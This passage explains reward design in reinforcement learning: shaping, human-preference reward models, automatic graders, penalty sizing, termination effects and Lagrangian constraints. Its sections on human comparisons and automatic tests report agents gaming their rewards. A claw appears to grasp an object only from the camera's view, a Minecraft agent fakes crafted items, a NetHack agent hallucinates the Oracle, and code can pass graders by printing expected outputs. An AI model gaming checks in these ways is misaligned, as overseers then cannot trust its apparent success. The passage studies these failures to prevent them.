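In the right-hand column, step 2 subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that step 1 added, and step 3 subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that step 2 added, which leaves only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the final situation has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

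Under potential-based shaping, single steps in a loop can earn points, but no policy can raise its return by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes this point to correct the summary, sometimes given, that a loop earns no extra reward. Suppose a robot stands still in a place with a potential of −10, and γ is 0.9. It receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 on every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting if it stands there forever. If it moves straight to a goal with a potential of 0, it receives the same 10 at once, plus the ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

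In CoastRunners, the rule would take away a target's points when the target reappears. A boat in the lagoon would then have no advantage over one that raced. The designers would still have to add a reward for finishing, because the game gave no points for the race itself. Potentials only preserve the best policy under the ordinary reward.

### When the guarantee holds

The potential must be 0 wherever an episode can end, including failures and time limits. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Klassen's example has a potential of 9 at the goal, but this does no harm because every episode ends there and, without discounting, every route gains the same 9 points.

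When an attempt can end in several ways, failing to set the potential to 0 at every ending can change which policy is best. Suppose the cup robot's potential rises by 1 for every 10 centimetres it moves from the table toward the sink, breaking the cup carries a 20-point penalty, and later points count in full. On one attempt the robot waits for someone to pass and runs out of time after 1 metre. On another it pushes past and breaks the cup after 3.5 metres. If the final potentials stay in place, waiting scores 10 and breaking the cup scores 35 − 20 = 15. If the potential is 0 at both endings, waiting scores 0 and breaking the cup scores −20.

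In tasks that never end, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed limits so that the leftover term shrinks toward 0. The potential may change during training, but each step must then use the old situation's potential as it was when the agent left and the new situation's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Programs that store old steps and train on them again can break this rule by updating only one of the two potentials.

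Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward for moving between situations is safe in every environment. Novelty rewards, like Whidden's, usually do not have the safe form. Bahrpeyma describes several corrections, including one that takes back all the novelty reward before the episode ends.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model that processes images and text to supply the potentials. Even inaccurate potentials leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but misleading ones can slow learning by sending the agent in the wrong direction for much of its training.

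The extra points add the same constant to every return, but they still help algorithms that learn from single steps. In Q-learning with a table, they have the same effect as starting the table with each square's potential instead of zeros, provided the agent chooses its actions in one of the usual ways. Designers can therefore think of a square's potential as a first guess at its value.

The best guess for each square would be its true value. In Jueng's five-by-five grid, the right move from a square worth 9.4 would then score −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 − 9.4 = 0. A step back to a square worth 8.83 would score −0.1 + 0.95 × 8.83 − 9.4 = −1.11. The agent could tell the two moves apart on the first try, without waiting for value to spread back from the goal. Nobody knows the true values beforehand, so designers estimate them. In one of the grids that Ng and colleagues used, each step carried a penalty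 of 1 point and a move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. Their potential for each square was minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of steps left.

An algorithm that compares only whole attempts gains nothing from potentials. When a language model answers the same question several times, every attempt starts from the same point, so the extra points change all the returns equally and subtracting the group's average removes them. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a similar limit when only the goal earns a reward, since all episodes that miss it have the same return, however close they came. Its method deliberately keeps nonzero potentials at the end of episodes, which gives up the guarantee but may speed up learning.

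### Points from human comparisons

Some behaviour, such as a good backflip, is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated jumping robot to do backflips by asking people which of two attempts looked better.

The robot begins with random movements. From time to time, a person watches two video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with these choices, and the robot's policy learns to earn higher scores. As the robot improves, people compare new clips and the reward model learns from those too.

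The reward model turns scores into a prediction about the person's choice. If it gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71 per cent. If the person picks the second clip, the algorithm adjusts the network to lower the first score relative to the second.

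OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while it gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task by hand, and the robot trained with that formula did a less elegant backflip.

People can also supply useful progress rewards without planning to. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The people comparing clips tended to prefer those that showed any progress toward passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score with a standard algorithm. On Q*bert, however, the agent trained on people's choices never learned to complete the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect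 that short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

When people compare clips of behaviour, they judge how it looks from one camera for a second or two. In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging it saw only this view and preferred these clips, so training made the behaviour more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The reward had failed because the people lacked information, so more comparisons from the same view would not have helped.

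A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training lets people mark down such habits as they appear.

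### Points from automatic tests

When a program can check the result of a task, the team can score it without people. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the agent's code on a set of tests. Such checks are practical to run on every attempt and always apply the same standard.

Checks measure only the condition someone wrote down. A check of the final number, for example, cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can write code that passes its tests and still contains security flaws.

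Many tests also measure a sign of success instead of success itself. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and craft tools, and rewarded it when certain items appeared in its inventory. The agent could click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear there without being crafted. The item earned points but was useless, so after collecting the points for a crafting table, the agent had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The game did not register these items as crafted, so a reward based on crafting events would have given no points for them.

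A version of the agent that had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck in the loophole. It crafted real items and went on to earn more with them. The researchers think it already knew how to craft real items well enough to reach the larger rewards that depend on real tools.

A task in the game NetHack had a similar weakness. The agent had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and the program checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. One agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, far more often than in earlier attempts. The researchers looked at its games and found that it stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it. Eating it made the agent hallucinate, which in NetHack randomly changes the appearance of every monster on each turn. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like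 the Oracle, and the program recorded a success.

Other agents had trained on this task without finding the trick. The researchers had given theirs extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress in NetHack, and they suspect that these rewards led it to explore more widely and reach rarer parts of the game. A team therefore has to recheck its tests whenever it improves the agent, because a stronger agent may find a loophole that a weaker one never reached.

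## Deciding how large a penalty should be

The training program adds a penalty to the agent's other rewards, so an agent trained to maximise its return will still take a penalised action whenever the gain from it is larger than the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 5 points for a collision, and a short cut through a busy corridor earns it 8 points more than the long way round. If the robot always bumps into someone in the corridor, the short cut is still worth 8 − 5 = 3 points more, and the robot will learn to take it. With a penalty of 9 points, the short cut is worth 1 point less than the long way, and the robot will learn to avoid it.

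Most accidents happen only some of the time, so the penalty has to be larger than if they were certain. If the robot hits someone on one trip in ten, a 5-point penalty lowers its average score by half a point per trip. The short way gains the robot 8 points, so the penalty has to exceed 80 points before the long way scores better, or 800 if the robot hits someone on one trip in a hundred. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the added chance of the accident.

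The size of a penalty therefore has to be judged against the other rewards. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about the collision penalties that researchers set by hand for simulated cars. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), for example, a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the episode continues after a crash. Before discounting, a car that reaches its goal scores 1 if it avoids collisions and 0.25 if it collides once, so cars gain by driving cleanly. But if a car can't reach its goal without a collision, it still scores more by colliding once and carrying on to the goal than the 0 it would get for staying put.

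### Comparing two outcomes

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks for a reward, several of which a team can do on paper before training. One is to choose two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way, add up the rewards for each, and see whether the better outcome has the higher total. The paper's driving example compares a car that stays parked, which everyone would prefer, with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip.

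They applied this check to published research on driving. Their survey covered 19 publications, ten of them in detail, and they could estimate both returns for nine of those ten. The crash had the higher return in seven of the nine. The table shows three of these seven and one reward that passed the check.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
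| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gave 1 point for each metre toward the destination and deducted 0.00002 of a point per unit of collision damage. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route had already earned 500 points, so the damage penalty had practically no effect. The crash would have needed an extra penalty of more than 501 points for the car to score less than a parked one. In the roundabout task, the penalty for a crash was 10 points, which a car could earn back in about a fifth of a second by driving at the speed that earned the most points.

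The 2020 reward had a different fault. It took away points whenever the car drove below the desired speed, so a car that stayed parked until the time limit lost thousands. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how such a penalty can lead a car stuck behind an obstacle to crash into it, because a long wait loses more points in total than the collision.

These returns depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the gaps are wide, and Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

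### The crash risk at which driving stops paying

A reward can rank a parked car above a crash and still make reckless driving worthwhile. To find out how much risk it allows, Knox and colleagues add a third outcome, a drive that reaches its destination, and solve

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the return and p, called the indifference point, is the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If the car succeeds more often than that, driving has the higher average return.

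In their example, a crash has a return of −10, staying parked −5 and success +10. The equation becomes −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below 1 − p, or 75 per cent.

For the intersection task in the table, p is 0.835, so driving scores better than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. The strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through a crowd, had a collision penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. That is about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. Its p was 0.962, so driving still scored better than waiting with about one crash in 26 trips. A car that stayed parked until the time limit lost 120 points, while one that arrived lost only about 31, so risky driving was often better than waiting.

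Each of those trips was only about 40 metres long, so the strictest of the nine rewards allowed roughly one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers crash in the United States. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of their age group by 37 to account for alcohol, but even with a moderate error, all nine rewards would still allow more frequent crashes than drunk teenagers have. The survey covers research from 2017 to 2020, and the worked example on simulated cars applies the same checks to the newer reward of Sisask and colleagues.

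A team can also choose an acceptable crash risk first and then use the equation to calculate the penalty. The table uses assumed returns of +10 for success and 0 for staying parked.

| Crash risk at which driving stops paying | Return a crash must have |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −10 |
| 1 in 10 | −90 |
| 1 in 100 | −990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −99,990 |

These are returns for the whole trip. If the car earns 500 points before it crashes, the penalty has to be 500 points larger.

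People have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every item in money to make the trade-offs explicit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivery is worth $10, the penalty for a fatal crash would then have to be more than a million times the reward for a delivery.

Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, but most training programs discount, so later penalties count for less. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and can no longer avoid a crash 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 10-point penalty for the crash counts for only 3.6 points at the moment of the mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) accounts for this delay in calculating how large a penalty must be to make every unsafe action worth less than a safe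 one.

### The objection that the car will not move

Large penalties can stop an untrained system from learning. Suppose a trip has a return of 10 if the car arrives safely and −990 if it crashes, and the untrained car crashes on half of its trips. Driving then has an average return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 990 = −490, while staying parked has a return of 0. Parking is the better choice at the car's current level of skill, so the car stays parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Researchers could therefore argue that collision penalties have to be lenient.

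Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for practice depends on how well the car currently drives, although the seriousness of a crash stays the same. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. With a crash return of −5, the same beginner averages +2.5 from driving, so practice is worthwhile. Once it crashes on one trip in 200, driving is worthwhile even with a crash return of −990. The low penalty is a temporary shaping reward, and the final stage of training uses the penalty that the team actually wants. Knox and colleagues did not test this proposal.

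### When a violation ends the episode

Many simulators end the episode as soon as the agent crashes or falls. This adds to the penalty only if the rewards in the missed steps would have been positive. The table assumes that 50 steps remain, the penalty for a collision is 20 points and later rewards count in full.

| Reward for each remaining step | Return from continuing | Return from colliding now | Better choice |
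|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +50 | −20 | Continue, by 70 points |
| 0 | 0 | −20 | Continue, by 20 points |
| −1 | −50 | −20 | Collide, by 30 points |

If an agent earns 1 point per step, a collision that ends the episode 50 steps early loses it 50 future points on top of the 20-point penalty, or 70 in total. If it instead loses 1 point per step, the same collision prevents 50 points of further losses, so colliding becomes the best choice. The same arithmetic applies to the wolf-and-sheep game discussed later, in which a simulated wolf learned to run into boulders.

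*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for finding faults in learning algorithms, includes two versions of a task in which the agent can move back and forth between two places until time runs out, or end the episode by going to a third. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to stay as long as possible in the first and leave at once in the second. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes early will do well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

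Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, encountered the problem when training a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting two pillars. At every step, the arm lost points in proportion to its distance from the target. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm learned to collide in every episode.

One remedy is to add a penalty for ending the episode early, larger than the losses the agent escapes. Another is an "alive bonus", a small reward for each step on which the episode continues. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either for simulated walkers and similar machines. In the table's last row, a bonus of 2 points per step would turn −1 into +1 and make continuing the better choice. If the bonus is too large, the agent can earn more by putting off the end of the task.

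If hitting a hazard ends the episode, a penalty that is too small can make hitting it the best policy. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) starts with a task in which the agent loses 1 point per move, the goal is two moves away and a hazard is one move away. The agent loses 2 points by going to the goal and only 1 by entering the hazard, so entering the hazard is the best policy. Going to the goal becomes the best policy once the agent loses more than 2 points for entering the hazard. If the last move to the goal often failed and had to be repeated, the agent would lose more points on the safe route, so the penalty would have to be larger.

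They generalise this into a formula for tasks without discounting. The penalty is large enough if it exceeds

(largest reward per step − smallest reward per step) × D / C

D is the highest average number of steps that any policy which eventually finishes can take to end the episode. C is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the example, the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the penalty must exceed 2. If D were 200 and C were 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 400.

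Teams can seldom calculate D and C for a realistic task, so the method in *ROSARL* estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. With a fixed penalty of 1 point, a standard algorithm and two algorithms designed to respect safety limits all learned short, risky routes. The estimated penalty greatly reduced collisions, but the robot also earned less reward. In a smaller test on a grid with lava, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and very large ones slowed learning.

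### Endings in proportion to the violation

Ending the episode at every violation can be too strict, because the agent never gets to practise recovering from a mistake. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, instead gives each violation a chance of ending the agent's future rewards, with a larger chance for larger violations. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains four-legged robots to move through cluttered spaces, ends the episode itself, but seldom does so for a collision early in training. The chance rises as the robot reaches its goal more often, so training starts leniently, as Knox and colleagues suggested. *SEA-Nav* also penalises a collision that ends the episode, so that the robot cannot gain by colliding repeatedly.

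*CaT* does not have to stop the simulation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which uses the method to train a spacecraft to catch a tumbling object, explains that the program multiplies both the current reward and the value of everything that follows by 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of ending.

This multiplication can undermine other penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found this flaw while designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. If δ is 0.5, a reward of +4 becomes +2, which discourages the violation. But a penalty of −4 for using too much power becomes −2, so breaking the limit halves the power penalty just when the robot is straining hardest. At δ = 1 the penalty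 disappears. They fix this by making every term zero or positive, for example by giving the robot up to 4 points for using little power instead of taking 4 away for using a lot.

### When a larger penalty does not help

A penalty that applies only on contact is zero whether the agent misses an obstacle by a millimetre or by ten centimetres. If the agent loses points for longer routes, the highest-scoring route passes as close to the obstacle as possible.

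Hao's arm couldn't observe the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same places in every episode, so it could learn where to go. With a penalty for collisions alone, it learned routes that passed within 9.6 millimetres of them. When Hao made the penalty 25 to 50 times larger, the arm learned to keep a safety margin in only one or two runs out of ten.

A penalty that began 8 centimetres from each pillar and grew as the arm came closer worked much better. The closest approach increased to 47.9 millimetres, though the path became about 19 per cent longer. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 to 5.5 centimetres without retraining the arm, the arm with the distance penalty still reached its target without a collision in more than 88 per cent of attempts, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for the arm without it.

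Flat penalties also don't reflect how bad a collision is. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many driving rewards take away the same number of points for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A car that cannot avoid a collision then gains nothing by braking first. The speed-based penalty in the crowd-driving task avoids this by deducting 1,500 points at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second.

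### Checking the rest of the reward

Changing one penalty changes its size relative to everything else in the reward, so a team has to check the other items too. Knox and colleagues found shaping rewards in 13 of the 19 publications, for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true one or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

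The remaining checks are shorter:

- **Loopholes.** If a trained agent does something unwanted, the team can compare the return of that episode with the return of the same episode without the unwanted behaviour. If the worse episode scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.
- **Missing items.** A reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort can produce a car that accelerates and brakes hard.
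- **Duplicated items.** A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, so together they may charge for it twice.
- **Tuning by trial and error.** All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used in the tests.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions for ending an episode. Without all four, nobody else can calculate the returns.

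Knox and colleagues do accept tuning for a separate shaping reward, or when the agent's behaviour shows the designers that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

More recent work turns the comparison of outcomes into a score. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask a person to rank several outcomes and compare that ranking with the one the reward produces. The score runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

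Their example gives +10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this risky driver make four options, which form six pairs. The rewards agree with the human ranking on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Because the score can be high despite a serious error, a team should also look at the pairs that disagree.

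Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two rewards for a small game. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time from the rewards alone, and 93 to 95 per cent of the time when they also had the score. The score used a ranking based on the game's own measure of success, so the test did not include the errors a human expert might make when ranking.

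The score also needs enough comparisons to work well. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, the score predicted which trained drivers people would prefer clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, but the main experiments had collected at most 40.

A team can also use comparisons to set the penalties in the first place. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models list the quantities that matter in a task, then generate imaginary outcomes that differ in at most two of them. For a pandemic policy, one outcome might have a strict lockdown and few critical cases, while the other has milder rules and more critical cases. Each choice between two outcomes narrows the range of possible penalties, and the agent doesn't need to be trained during this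 process.

In one test on giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, a language model chose between imaginary outcomes based on a written description of the aims. The resulting reward scored 0.85 on the measure from Muslimani and colleagues, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. The direct method did better on one of two traffic rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can choose sensibly between imaginary outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

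When a program awards the points, as in much language-model training, a team can test that program. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs, to automatic graders of code and other answers. If a grader gives points to code that merely prints the expected output, the team can fix the grader before using it to train a model.

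## Penalising without making the agent do nothing

An agent that can lose points but never earn any gets its best return by doing nothing. Suppose the cup robot loses 2 points for each knock and 20 for a broken cup, but the designers forget to reward delivery. Standing still then scores 0, the highest possible score. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

A reward for success does not stop an agent from learning to do nothing if the agent never succeeds. Suppose an agent fails a hard task four times and loses 1 point for every forbidden action. It takes one forbidden action in each of the first two attempts and two in the third, then gives up immediately on the fourth. The scores are −1, −1, −2 and 0, with an average of −1. Giving up has an advantage of +1, the highest of the four, so training that compares the attempts with each other makes giving up more likely.

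### Scoring actions apart from the outcome

Li and Shi wanted to train AI agents that phone banks and other companies on a customer's behalf. Such an agent might break rules to settle a billing dispute, for example by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's identity check. A reward for settling disputes would still give it full points. Because breaking the rules is often faster, training on that reward can make violations more common.

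The RLVP method keeps the outcome reward and adds a separate score for individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, taking into account the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program penalises only the words of that action, whereas a plain group comparison would spread the penalty over every word of the attempt. If the action fulfils a duty, such as completing the identity check, its words receive a credit. The program scales the two scores separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward does not outweigh the occasional action scores.

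Li and Shi favour penalties over progress rewards because a program can detect many bad moves reliably but can seldom recognise progress. For example, it can easily check whether a call was made during business hours, but it has much more difficulty judging whether a conversation is bringing a refund closer.

They give four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all "unproductive steps" by taking no steps.
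2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on penalties alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule. In their tests, learning was slower and less stable without these credits.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action early in training, and that it cannot earn the credit by faking it.

To satisfy the last rule, Li and Shi added a few scripted demonstrations. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, so it never earned credit for that step. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration, the trained agent solved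 new versions of the task every time.

The last rule also excludes using another language model to decide whether an action complied. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with a copy of the model in training. The copy caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on its judgements never completed the task. Agents trained with the fixed rules committed less than half as many violations and completed the task 33 per cent of the time on average over three runs. Their success varied so much between runs that one good run could account for the whole average.

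### Fewer violations without less activity

The most realistic test of RLVP used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which a model types real commands into an isolated computer system. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. Li and Shi trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) five times with each method.

| | Outcome reward and action scores | Outcome reward only |
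|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |

Action scores made the agent safer without making it passive. With them, it committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one for each productive action without them. The difference in tasks solved was smaller than the variation between runs.

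The model solved few tasks with either method, so the test does not show whether a more capable model would keep its success rate. Results from simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, which models of up to 8 billion parameters could solve, provide some evidence that it would. On those tasks, training on the outcome alone led to violations in nearly every episode, while action scores brought violations close to zero and kept success high.

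A larger model was trained on penalties alone to prove mathematical theorems step by step. It lost points for each step that caused an error and earned nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because it could avoid errors by not attempting the proof. Adding a credit for progress to the same penalty prevented this collapse in only one of three runs. Three other scoring schemes, which gave credits and no penalties, prevented it in every run.

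Poorly chosen rules can also lead to inaction. Li and Shi tried general rules, such as confirming before making a change, in a simulation of airline customer service. The agent learned that it would never break them if it made no risky changes, and it soon stopped acting. Rules taken from the airline's policies avoided this, but training with them did no better than training on the outcome alone. In one comparison, the average training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with such rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 without them. The rules could exclude forbidden changes but didn't indicate which permitted change the customer wanted.

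All these tests stand in for real phone calls, which a team cannot replay thousands of times. Li and Shi expect the same mechanism to work in deployment, but not to produce the same numbers.

### Language models that learn only from wrong answers

Language models can nevertheless improve when training penalises wrong answers and ignores right ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A program scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. Some runs updated the model using only the right answers, and others using only the wrong ones. The table shows the share of test problems that the model answered correctly at least once.

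| Answers used in training | In 1 attempt | In 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with group comparison | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

A model trained by penalising wrong answers did almost as well on its first attempt at a problem as one trained by the usual method. It also kept the variety in its answers, which helps when a model has many attempts. A model rewarded only for right answers repeated the solutions it had already found, so it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training.

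Penalties can help here because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 50 per cent, the right one with 40 per cent and another wrong one with 10 per cent. If the first answer is penalised in one policy-gradient update, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the probabilities become 30, 59 and 11 per cent. The right answer gains most because it was already the more likely of the two alternatives. If it had started at 10 per cent and the other wrong answer at 40 per cent, the other wrong answer would have gained most.

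A wrong solution contains many ordinary words, and the penalty applies to those too. This does little damage, because the change in a word's score shrinks as its probability approaches 100 per cent. However, Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, though not when they included right answers at one-tenth weight. They tested only models from the Qwen family, which already reason well in mathematics.

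These results are compatible with the collapse that Li and Shi observed. The theorem prover lost points for faulty steps and could avoid this penalty by taking no steps. A language model that has to answer a mathematics question cannot do the same, because a program that looks for the correct number will also mark an empty reply as wrong. Only a right answer avoids the penalty, so the penalty works like a reward for the outcome. If the program gave −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for either a right answer or "I don't know", the language model could also learn to avoid answering.

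### Setting a limit and letting the penalty adjust

Even with a good outcome reward, a team has to choose the size of each penalty. If the team uses a constraint instead, it chooses how many violations to accept, and the training program finds the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The team sets an acceptable collision rate, and the program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

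The program counts violations separately from the reward. It looks for the policy with the highest average return among those that average no more than d violations. During training, the agent maximises

return − λ × violations

where λ (lambda) is the current penalty for one violation. After each round, the program adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violations − d))

The number η (eta) sets how quickly the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it. The "max" stops the penalty from becoming negative and rewarding violations. Researchers call this a Lagrangian method because λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

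For example, the delivery robot described earlier hits someone on one in ten trips through the busy corridor, and never on the long way. The corridor still scores higher as long as the penalty for a collision is below 80 points. The team allows 2 collisions per 100 trips, sets η to 6 and starts with a penalty of 0. In each round, the robot trains until it settles on the higher-scoring route, and the program then counts its collisions over 100 trips.

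| Round | λ | Route | Collisions | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Corridor | 10 | 0 + 6 × (10 − 2) = 48 |
| 2 | 48 | Corridor | 10 | 48 + 6 × (10 − 2) = 96 |
| 3 | 96 | Long way | 0 | 96 + 6 × (0 − 2) = 84 |
| 4 | 84 | Long way | 0 | 84 + 6 × (0 − 2) = 72 |

In round 5 the penalty is below 80 again, so the robot returns to the corridor and has another 10 collisions. The penalty jumps to 120 and takes four rounds to fall back to 72. From then on, the robot uses the corridor in one round out of five. It averages 2 collisions per 100 trips, with 10 in the round when it uses the corridor and none in the other four.

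The best policy within the limit would consistently take the corridor on one trip in five. A fixed penalty does not train the robot to do this. The robot always takes the corridor if the penalty is below 80 points and never takes it if the penalty is above 80. At exactly 80, every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

Real programs usually adjust λ while the policy is still changing. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a software library for this kind of training, uses a limit of 25 violations per episode, a starting penalty of 0.001 and an η of 0.035. If the agent averages 50 violations, the rule above gives a new penalty of 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. The program then calculates a reward advantage and a violation advantage for each action. It subtracts λ times the violation advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ, so that a large penalty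 does not make the updates too large.

An action has a positive violation advantage if it leads to more violations than expected in that situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a second network often learns to predict future violations so that the program can calculate this advantage. The program can then discourage a risky turn several steps before the collision.

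### Adjustable penalties compared with fixed ones

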